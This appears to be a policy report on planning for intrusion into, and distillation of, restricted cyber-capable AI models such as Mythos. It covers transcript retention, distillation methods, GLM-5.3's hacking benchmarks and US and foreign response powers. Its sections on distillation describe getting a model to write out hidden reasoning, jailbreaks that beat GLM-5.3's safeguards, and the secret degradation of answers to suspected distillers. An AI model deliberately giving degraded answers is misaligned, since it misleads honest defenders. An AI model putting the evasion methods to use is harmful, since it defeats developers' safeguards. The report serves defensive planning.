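Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform that offers them, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026). The rule also applied to Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 released to the public with cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company needed the data to study and counter jailbreaks, and that the rule created real difficulties with customers. Before June, some customers had *zero data retention*, meaning Anthropic stored none of their prompts or answers. It is not publicly known whether the vendor in the April case had this arrangement.

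Keeping transcripts for 30 days would have covered the whole April intrusion, provided that Anthropic stopped deletion promptly. But if an intruder used the model steadily for 90 days before anyone noticed, only the last third of the transcripts would remain, and another day's worth would be lost for each day the developer delayed stopping deletion. Anthropic found the January break-in about seven months later because it still had the transcripts of its own tests. Under a 30-day rule, those transcripts would have been deleted by early March.

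A state intruder would probably be patient, so keeping transcripts from a restricted cyber model for 30 days is too short. A year would be easier to justify, but the transcripts contain flaws that approved users have not yet repaired, and a thief who stole the archive would get those flaws without needing access to the model. One compromise is to keep full transcripts for a few months and basic records for a year or more. The basic records would show who used which model, when and how much. Investigators could use them to learn when the intrusion began and whose transcripts are missing, but not which flaws the intruder found.

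*Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a planned Anthropic system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. The customer stores the prompts and answers, and Anthropic's software checks them there. Until the system is available, eligible members of the verification programme who already have zero data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2, so Anthropic might have no transcripts of their use to search after an intrusion. Once the system is running, the evidence will be with the customer, whose own security may have failed. A government that relies on reconstructing intrusions should therefore insist that approved users keep their own logs for a set period and hand them over after an incident.

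### What the intruder keeps

The most dangerous things an intruder keeps after revocation are working exploits for unrepaired flaws, which the intruder can use immediately without the model. A list of unrepaired flaws takes more work to turn into an attack, though another model may be able to do that work. Both become less useful as software makers issue fixes and users install them, so the warnings in step five limit the damage more than closing the account does.

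As with stolen weights, investigators can rarely prove that they have recovered every copy of the model's answers, so the plan should assume that the intruder has kept them all and may have shared some.

An intruder using a single contractor's account would collect far fewer answers for training another model than a distillation campaign does. But those answers might include complete worked examples of how to build an exploit, which a public model's safeguards are meant to withhold.

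## Planning for distillation of cyber capabilities

After a distillation campaign, the developer can count the answers its model gave but cannot tell what another model learned from them. By September 2026, a Chinese open-weight model could build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, and nobody has shown publicly how much of that ability came from American models.

### How a rival trains on another model's answers

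Distillation in the strict sense trains a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next word. Outside customers rarely see all of these probabilities, so they train the student to imitate the text the teacher produces.

The rival starts by choosing tasks that exercise a skill the student model lacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. A single prompt like this could come from any user, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are a sign of distillation.

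Next, the rival sends the tasks to the teacher, usually asking for the reasoning as well as the answer, because the reasoning teaches the student a method. Many American developers therefore hide their models' reasoning. DeepSeek, one of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accused in February, got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

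The rival then filters the answers, removing duplicates, refusals and mistakes. It can check code by running it, but needs a human or another model to judge an essay. Filtering also protects the rival against sabotage, since a developer that suspects a customer of distillation may deliberately send worse answers.

Finally, the rival trains the student on what is left. The simplest method, *supervised fine-tuning*, adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to produce the teacher's text. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes another option, in which the student attempts a problem many times, the teacher scores the attempts, and training favours whatever scored well. This is a form of *reinforcement learning*, or learning by trial and reward. The teacher may need to write only a few words to score each attempt, so the number of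 answers taken is a poor guide to how much the student learned.

### What a student learns well and badly

The clearest measurement comes from DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a much smaller open model by training that model on about 800,000 selected examples. The smaller model then solved 72.6% of the problems in an American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same small model by reinforcement learning alone, without R1's answers, it solved only 47.0%.

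These were short problems with easily checked answers, and DeepSeek could train on R1's full reasoning, which an outsider would not have. Results for outsiders are less consistent. CNAS cites limited measurements of public distilled models by the research group Epoch AI as showing meaningful gains on particular tests. But Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that researchers have often seen a teacher model's answers unexpectedly make the student model worse. He considers working out how to use those answers a research problem in its own right.

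Exploit-building is harder to copy than school mathematics because it takes so many steps. The model reads the code, runs the program, studies how it crashed and tries something else, possibly hundreds of times. A finished exploit reveals little about that process, so a rival would learn far more from a record of every command the model ran and every result it got back during a successful attempt.

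Small differences in skill also add up over a long task. If a task has 50 steps that must all go right, a teacher that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish about 36% of such tasks, while a student that manages 95% will finish about 8%. The student will also make mistakes that the teacher never made, so the teacher's records contain no examples of how to recover from them. Reinforcement learning helps because the student practises on its own mistakes.

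Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released with open weights in June 2026. On narrow cyber tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on longer tasks it was closer to a model seven months older than GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026), the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, also found GLM-5.2's cyber skill to be on a par with that of Opus 4.6. These gaps are consistent with distillation, but they would also appear if a company had done less training on long tasks.

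### The campaigns American companies and agencies have reported

Anthropic's February disclosure covers three companies, which it identified with what it calls high confidence.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship | Synchronised traffic and shared payment methods; account data that led to specific researchers |
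| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Account data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Account data and infrastructure; timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies bought it through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic closed an account, a new one took its place. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting data for an unreleased model. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

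OpenAI complained about distillation in a February memo to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Yusuf Mahmood told the committee in April. According to CNAS, OpenAI has also reported that distillers change their methods as its defences improve. Google has described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning. In July Michael Kratsios, whose April memo on Chinese distillation is known as NSTM-4, accused Moonshot of trying to copy Anthropic's Fable model, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*.

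The most detailed government account is joint advisory AA26-251A, which the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published on 8 September. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of *tokens* (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models. They call distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. The companies allegedly spread their requests over several providers, switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

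Two of the accusations matter most for cyber planning. The agencies say Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. They also say Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. Z.ai wanted these to develop step-by-step reasoning, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies list many other skills the companies sought, including software engineering, mathematics, legal work and customer service, but they do not list exploit-building.

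In the advisory, the agencies say the Chinese government likely knew about the campaigns, but SecureWorld points out that they offer no direct evidence that it directed them. The advisory's dates also conflict. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, yet they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources. Those models came out in August and September 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but a government would need to clear this up before punishing DeepSeek on this evidence.

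China rejected the advisory the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", and the ministry told Washington to stop making unfounded accusations, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, noted that the ministry had not disputed any specific allegation and that no company was known to have done so. The three companies accused in February had also said nothing publicly when TechInformed covered Anthropic's disclosure. Outsiders therefore have only the American account to examine, although the companies' silence is not an admission.

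### What the data costs

The 16 million exchanges average about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts. Over three months that would be about seven a day, fewer than many ordinary customers send. A limit on each account would therefore catch little unless the developer set it low enough to inconvenience ordinary customers.

Usage per account varied widely around the average. Moonshot made its 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts, according to Anthropic, so the accounts must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each. A limit might have slowed Moonshot down, at least until it opened more accounts.

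The data is also cheap. At an assumed 2,000 tokens an exchange, 16 million exchanges come to 32 billion tokens, which would cost about $480,000 at $15 per million. Lambert's estimate, which CNAS cites, is 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, which would cost $2.25 million to $6 million at the same price. Resellers have offered access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official rate. The rival still has to pay for staff and for the chips that train the student, but the data costs very little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to train a leading model from scratch.

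A collection aimed at hacking might cost even less. Anthropic uses a test called ExploitBench, in which a model tries to build complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts. At that rate, a rival would need about 7,300 attempts to collect 1,000 successes. If each attempt used a million tokens, again at $15 per million, the collection would cost about $110,000.

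Access is the obstacle to distilling cyber capabilities. To use Mythos Preview, a rival would have to get into an approved user's account and run thousands of long hacking tasks without anyone noticing. Those tasks would be far more conspicuous than the April intruders' requests for simple websites. A rival using a public model would have to get past its safeguards thousands of times, or copy only its programming skill and hope that this made the rival's own model better at hacking.

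### Whether anyone has copied cyber capability

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026).

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September. On ExploitBench, it built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a second test, of 100 tasks drawn from open-source software, it scored 4% and Mythos Preview scored 6%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero on the second test. Vonk also describes a trial in which a researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it.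 The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic analysis behind those figures, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anyone can also retrain GLM-5.3 to remove its refusals entirely, for about $1,200 according to Vonk. CAISI reached a similar view of the model's abilities, and on 17 September called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

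A capability that Anthropic had restricted in April was available to anyone by September. To conclude that Z.ai got it by distillation, officials would need to show that the company collected answers from a model with that capability, that those answers could teach the capability to another model, that Z.ai used them to train GLM-5.3, and that GLM-5.3 would have been much worse at hacking without them.

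There is decent evidence that Z.ai collected the answers. The advisory names GPT-5.5 as one of the sources, and AISI says GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. The timing also fits, since Z.ai had the data by mid-2026 and announced GLM-5.3 in August.

It is less clear whether the answers could teach hacking. OpenAI's safeguards should have blocked many requests for exploits, though jailbreaks often work. But Z.ai may not have needed exploits. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning. If that is right, a rival that copies a model's coding and reasoning will also get some of its hacking skill. This route is more worrying for planners because safeguards that block only hacking requests don't stop it.

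No public evidence shows which data Z.ai used for GLM-5.3 or how much difference the answers from American models made. According to CNAS, measuring that difference would require researchers to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, but they have neither the original model nor the data. The training runs alone would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

CNAS instead infers that distillation helps these companies from the fact that they keep doing it. They are capable and in a very competitive market, so continuing without benefit would be "a remarkable strategic error". This argument is weaker than it sounds, because at a cost of half a million dollars, or even six million, distillation does not have to help much to be worth doing. CNAS's better evidence is remarks by Chinese researchers, including one at Fudan University who said that the country's AI companies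 "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

### Other ways to get the same ability

Reinforcement learning is the most plausible alternative to copying. It suits exploits unusually well because a computer can test whether each attempt works, without a teacher model. A developer with good programmers, enough chips and a collection of old software flaws could spend months training its model to exploit them. A teacher model's answers would not be essential, though DeepSeek's comparison suggests they would make training much faster, at least for a small model.

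Companies can also buy data. Resellers can keep copies of every question and answer that passes through their accounts, and Lawfare describes the resulting logs as a by-product that helps power distillation in China. A developer that bought these logs could train on American models' answers without opening an account. The House Homeland Security Committee, which investigated Chinese models jointly with the Select Committee, found that American firms were helping to supply training data to Chinese developers. Data from Chinese vendors seems to be less useful. One Chinese team told Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, that the data it had bought was poor and a waste of time.

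Chinese developers can also distil each other's models. CNAS notes that once one company has distilled an American model's skills, the others can copy them freely from that company, especially if it publishes the weights. The American developer would not see this further copying in its own traffic.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot allegedly trained on data from Fable 5, is the closest public case to the one planners fear, in which a rival copies a restricted model through its public counterpart. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench when CAISI tested it, ahead of GLM-5.2. CAISI records how far a model gets towards a working exploit, so the figure may not be comparable with Anthropic's counts of complete exploits. The result suggests that K3 may have gained hacking skill from the Fable 5 data, but Moonshot could have improved the model in other ways at the same time.

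For the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in October that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while the previous model had scored 33%. The new model therefore kept 48 of the 57.5 points gained over the previous model, about 83%, without the material that taught attacks directly. Most of the skill must have come from something else in the training, presumably better programming and reasoning.

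This fits Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview and makes both simple accounts of GLM-5.3 less convincing. Z.ai did not need a stock of stolen exploits to build a model that can hack, but distillation may still have helped a great deal by improving the general skills that hacking depends on. Z.ai most likely combined its own reinforcement learning with answers from American models, in proportions that outsiders cannot work out.

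Uncertainty about where GLM-5.3 learned its skills matters more for sanctions than for defence. A hospital with unpatched software faces the same danger either way, but to impose sanctions for theft, the government would have to show that Z.ai took something. It would be much safer to claim that Z.ai had collected the data by mid-2026 than that it had copied the ability to hack.

### Developers' defences and who pays for them

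Identity checks are meant to keep distillers from opening accounts. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudulent customers used most. This makes access harder for students and small companies, who often have less paperwork to show. It also does little to stop a reseller who signs up under a real person's name and passes the access on.

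Detection across accounts is more promising, because a distiller can make each account look ordinary but finds it harder to make thousands look unrelated. Developers can look for shared payment methods, matching prompts, synchronised timing and new accounts that use their full allowance at once. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend comparing a subscription's price with how heavily the customer uses it.

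A developer can only search the traffic it sees. When customers use Claude through Amazon's cloud, their requests go to Amazon, which promises not to share them with the model's developer. Some other services pass customers' requests to several developers, so each developer sees only part of a distillation campaign. The agencies want developers, cloud companies and these intermediaries to pool their information. SecureWorld notes that the agencies do not name anyone to organise this or explain what legal protection the companies would need. A government could appoint an organiser and provide that protection before the next campaign, which is probably the most useful thing it can do about distillation at the collection stage.

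Even a good detector will flag many honest customers, because distillers are rare. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It will flag about 21,600 distiller accounts and nearly 50,000 legitimate ones, so about 70% of the flagged accounts will be legitimate. Developers can reduce these errors by looking for groups of linked accounts, but they should not close an account on a single warning sign.

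Hiding a model's reasoning denies distillers some of the most useful training data. LawAI sees no evidence that distillers have obtained complete hidden reasoning, as opposed to explanations a model writes on request. Hiding the reasoning also prevents honest users from checking how the model reached its answer. It protects hacking skills less well than other skills, because an AI agent often runs its commands on the customer's own machine. The customer can record every command and result, and a student model needs those records to learn long tasks.

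Developers can also give suspected distillers worse answers. The agencies recommend doing this subtly and without telling the customer, since a distiller who knew would switch to another account. SecureWorld lists their suggested methods, including shallower reasoning, different but still correct routes to an answer, and changes of style. According to the agencies, distillers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

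Deliberately weakened answers could seriously harm honest users in security work. A defender who receives one may miss a flaw or install a patch that does not work, and will have no reason to suspect the model. The agencies say developers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes. The same rule should cover everyone in the approved-user programmes, and developers should confirm who a customer is before they weaken answers to any request about security flaws. If developers are suspicious enough to weaken an answer, refusing is safer than giving one that looks sound.

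None of these defences has stopped distillation. Just Security, a national security law journal, argues that private companies' technical measures are not enough and that the government needs to penalise the companies responsible for distillation. The defences can still make a campaign slower and more expensive, and a few months' delay can give defenders time to install fixes.

### When to start the plan

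Nobody can reliably trace a model's skills back to its training data, so a plan for distillation needs separate triggers for when someone collects a model's answers and when a capable model appears.

A developer that detects a distillation campaign should tell the government which model the campaign targeted, how many answers it collected and whether any of them involved finding or exploiting flaws. A campaign aimed at customer-service skills is a commercial matter that can wait. Campaigns that collect long records of security work, and any attempt to collect answers from a restricted model, need a response the same day. The developer should block those requests at once, even if it would learn more by letting them continue.

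For other campaigns, the benefits of watching may outweigh the harm of letting them continue. Closing accounts achieves little if the reseller replaces them, and the requests reveal what the rival's next model is meant to do. Anthropic could see from MiniMax's traffic that a model specialising in coding and tool use was coming. A government with that information could start preparing software owners before the release.

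The second trigger should be a test result, regardless of who built the model or how. Officials would need to agree in advance which result counts, such as producing complete exploits at at least half the rate of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 would have easily met that threshold.

Testing also needs to be fast. If Z.ai kept to its timetable, it released the weights around 28 August, and CAISI published its assessment about three weeks later. A testing team that could start on the day of the announcement would have had two weeks to warn the owners of critical systems before anyone could download the model. Not every developer will give that much notice, so the team should already have its tests, chips and contacts in place.

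## Deciding in advance who acts and under what powers

For each decision in a contingency plan, officials have to settle who makes it, what evidence that person needs, which law allows it, and who takes over if that person is unavailable. In 2026 the White House issued three documents that give American agencies tasks relevant to the loss of a dangerous model, but none of them puts anyone in charge of the whole response.

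### What to settle before an event

A lead agency's job is to keep a single record of what has happened and to settle disputes between the other agencies, and it does not need to hold every power to do this. After an intrusion into a restricted model, the FBI might want the intruder's account left open to help identify them, while CISA might want it closed before it starts warning software makers. The lead agency has to choose within hours, and both agencies need to have agreed beforehand to accept its choice.

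Government lawyers can work out in advance which law would support an order to suspend a service or preserve records, and draft the order with the names left blank. Where no law would support the order, the government needs the company's consent, which is much easier to negotiate before an incident.

The standard of evidence should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. To use invented figures, if suspending a restricted service for a day would cost its users $2 million and an intruder would do $40 million of damage in that day, suspension is worth it when the chance of an intrusion is above 5%. Sanctions need far more certainty. If punishing an innocent company does three times as much harm as punishing a guilty one does good, officials should be at least 75% sure. If a plan set a single standard for both decisions, officials would suspend the service too late or impose sanctions too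 early.

Deputies matter because a few people hold many of the jobs. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide written in June for people considering government work, notes that the NSA Director also commands US Cyber Command and oversees the security of classified and military networks. If attackers used a stolen model against those networks, the Director would have three urgent jobs at once. Marco Rubio was both Secretary of State and acting national security adviser. CISA was on its third acting director and had lost about a third of its staff in a year.

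### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mainly with AI models before their release. It directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests of how well models can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA Director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

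The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building would be covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit.

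This should help contingency planners, because officials who have already tested a model know what a thief could do with it, and investigators can use a list of early partners to decide where to look first after an intrusion. But the 30 days are counted back from a planned release, and a model that a developer keeps for its own use, as Anthropic planned to do with Model 2, has no release date. Rosen and Covino saw the same problem in CAISI's testing agreements, which appeared to cover only models meant for the public.

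In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the order would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the reviews were too short. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers. A government that tests restricted models therefore also needs to plan for a loss from its own systems.

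People disagree over whether the NSA should have this role. It has some of the government's best technical staff and is used to handling secrets, but according to Horizon, OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations. The obvious candidate is Commerce's testing centre. In November *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. In an emergency, the choice of agency matters less than having a test result that both the developer and the decision-maker will accept.

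### The two memoranda

Three days after the order, the president signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of it concerns how the military and intelligence agencies buy and use AI, but one paragraph gives the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA Director 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI, "including from malicious distillation attacks". The partners might share intelligence about threats, test each other's defences, vet staff and improve security at data centres.

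Agencies must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval if national security staff depend on it. This is meant to stop a supplier from withdrawing a model during a conflict, but it could complicate the response to an intrusion. If an intruder got into a restricted model on a classified cloud, the developer might not be able to shut down the service by itself, as it could on its own servers. The plan therefore needs to name an official who can approve a shutdown at any hour.

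NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response", which covers preparation, detection, analysis, repair and recovery when a system malfunctions or loses data. The term appears nowhere else in the public text, though a classified annex due within 90 days may use it. The definition would probably cover stolen weights, since their theft is a kind of data loss, but it fits distillation poorly because the developer's system keeps working and loses no data.

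The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy addressed distillation in a separate memorandum, NSTM-4, which it sent to agency heads on 23 April. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists four government commitments: to share information with American AI companies about who was behind distillation campaigns and how the campaigns worked, to help the companies coordinate, to develop best practices with them for detecting and countering distillation, and to explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

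The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI partly fulfilled the commitments on information and best practices, but left open who would coordinate the companies. NSTM-4 promised only to explore accountability measures. IAPS, the think tank that published Rosen and Covino's memo, also published *AI Distillation Attacks*, which called for specific accountability mechanisms and further policy on how distillers get advanced chips.

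### Whether the agencies met their deadlines

The White House says it finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that it would not disclose the contents, who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. The order requires secrecy for the tests but not for the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting had agreed to the arrangement, but that the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

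Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a published test would show attackers what officials look for. But it causes problems in an emergency, because a software company or a hospital cannot plan around a procedure it has never seen. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a measure of capability or computing power, so that developers would know whether to expect a review.

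The 120-day deadlines in NSPM-11 fell on 3 October, and there seems to be no public confirmation that the agencies met them. Defense One (2026) reported that an NSA official spoke in August of "a lot of conversations" with industry, especially the leading developers. The official did not name the companies or disclose whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. The partnerships may well exist by now, but outsiders cannot tell, including smaller developers that want to know whom to call after a theft.

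### Who would act in the United States today

The table lists the most likely decision-makers at the end of 2026. Some entries are inferences from agencies' existing work, because the public documents do not make clear who would decide in every case.

| Decision | Who would probably make it | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Is this model dangerous enough to need special handling? | The NSA Director | The threshold is secret, and developers take part by choice |
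| Has someone stolen the weights? | The developer, with the FBI and intelligence agencies | Who decides if they disagree |
| Should the service stop? | The developer, or the Commerce Department under export law | What happens if export law does not fit the case |
| How should companies work together against distillation? | The NSA's AI Security Center is best placed | No agency has clear public responsibility for organising them |
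| Which software owners need a warning? | CISA, with the vulnerability clearinghouse that the Treasury leads | Whether CISA has enough staff |
| What should allies hear? | The State Department and the Director of National Intelligence | Whether the framework limits what officials can share |

Commerce played a much larger part than the documents had assigned it. The executive order gave the department only a consulting role, through its standards agency, and NSPM-11 did not mention it. Within ten days of the order, Commerce had used export-control law to restrict Anthropic's models, the most forceful step any agency took that year.

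A newer body, the White House's AI task force, might become the lead. On 29 September the president and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary safety accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force that oversees it (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The task force adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). In December it gave the companies until the end of the month to set up internal safety monitoring and hire outside auditors. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

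Auditors could find weak security before a thief does, and Clayton's office is well placed to combine intelligence with companies' reports. But these deadlines concern prevention, and missing them carries no penalty. To lead a response, the task force would also need an agreed way to settle disputes between departments that don't answer to Clayton.

All of these arrangements rely heavily on cooperation, which is a serious weakness when a company's interests differ from the government's. A company that suspects its weights have been stolen may want to wait for proof before telling anyone, and a cloud provider may refuse to search its customers' records without a legal order. The weakness matters less for an intrusion, because the developer usually wants the intruder out as much as the government does.

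### Proposals for a standing crisis plan

Complaints that the US government was improvising began before Mythos Preview. The Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development* argued that the government was already shaping AI development without a strategy. It noted that the White House's legislative framework, released in March, contained nothing on evaluating the safety of frontier models. In June the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the restriction on Anthropic's new models chaotic and suggested that it might show how the administration would regulate AI.

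Rosen and Covino offer the most developed alternative for crises. Under their proposal, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would track foreign computing power, models, research and the movement of skilled staff. It would work with CAISI and the National Cyber Director to choose measurable signs that a capability was nearing a dangerous level. Each sign would have a response set in advance, so officials would not have to start a policy debate when it appeared. The approach suits distillation well, since a Chinese model's score on an exploit test could automatically trigger more funding for defensive tools.

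Tying a fixed response to a warning sign can also go wrong, because developers may train their models for a known test, or a model may become dangerous in a way that nobody chose to measure. Warning signs work best for starting preparations that are easy to reverse, such as extra testing or calls to software makers. Officials should still decide case by case whether to punish a company or take a service away from its users.

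Rosen and Covino propose a Rapid Emergency Assessment Council for Threats (REACT) that could call on a reserve of already vetted outside experts. The reserve matters because few officials can judge whether a stolen model is worth running or what a million transcripts reveal about an intruder, and vetting an expert after the theft could take longer than the emergency lasts.

NSPM-11 has taken up part of this idea. It gave the government's personnel office 120 days to begin setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts. REACT would assess threats and response plans, and its main power would be to convene experts. This would give the decision-maker better evidence but would not settle who that person is, so a plan built on the council would still need a lead official.

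The same memo asks Congress to establish CAISI in law, with at least $84 million a year. This may be the most useful proposal in practice and the easiest to overlook. The centre's assessments of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were some of the best public evidence about what had spread, and its ability to produce more should not depend on who has influence in the White House at the time.

### How other governments divide the work

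The European Union has the clearest formal powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models against cyberattack and to report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, test models and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

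Those powers suit slow problems better than emergencies. Withdrawing a model from the EU market cuts off European customers but does not affect a stolen copy. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the reporting duty is also uncertain, because the Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, which fill in much of the detail, do not bind companies or courts. They are the most authoritative reading of the Act until a court rules. An American developer that never offers a model in Europe may fall outside the rules altogether, even if someone later uses that model to attack European hospitals.

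Britain relies on expertise instead. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helps organisations respond to serious cyberattacks. The two complement each other, since the institute can estimate what a stolen model can do and the centre knows which organisations to warn. Neither was set up with the power to order a developer to suspend a model, so a British plan needs either a minister with that legal power or the developer's consent.

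Germany is building a similar capacity. According to LawAI, its National Security Council decided on 8 June to create an AI Security Institute, partly to understand the security implications of frontier models.

Chinese guidance on emergencies at generative AI services divides the response into four phases: preparation, monitoring and warning, incident handling, and review. China's 2023 rules for these services also allow regulators to order a provider to suspend its service. The United States lacks this combination of a set procedure and a power to stop the service. The Chinese arrangement would help with an intrusion into a Chinese company's service, but not with a model like GLM-5.3 once people have downloaded its weights.

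CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state laws with foreign ones and finds four recurring duties: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. All four fall on the developer and mostly apply before anything goes wrong, so a country could adopt them all without deciding who acts after a theft.

### What an ally can do when the developer is abroad

Most governments that would be harmed by the loss of an American model have no authority over the company that made it, so they cannot search its logs or close user accounts. In June they also learned that the US government could cut off their access without warning. NSPM-11 asks the State Department to develop a strategy for engaging allies on threats from foreign AI, which is different from telling them that an American model has been lost. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted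 that it was unclear whether the unpublished framework prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

An ally's best opportunity to arrange a warning comes before the event. It can make its own agreement with the developer, perhaps in return for testing the model or hosting a data centre. Under the agreement, the developer would promise to warn the ally within a set number of hours, and each side would name a contact. The ally can also ask Washington for the same promise. Neither promise is certain to hold in a crisis, so the ally should also be able to learn of a loss through its own intelligence or approved users.

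An allied government can still use its powers at home. If a copy of the weights sits in a data centre on its territory, its police can seize the machines or order the operator to preserve records. It can ask local cloud companies to look for customers running the stolen model. It can direct its hospitals and utilities to install urgent fixes before anyone establishes who was responsible. If its defenders depend on an American model, it should also arrange access to a second one, since a suspension meant to stop an intruder may cut off those defenders too.

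### The dispute over a power to block a model

In the American debate over compulsory powers, Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have used the executive order to create a licensing system without invoking an existing statute, which the order does not do, or getting a new one from Congress. In practice, companies have behaved as though they needed permission. On 26 June, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

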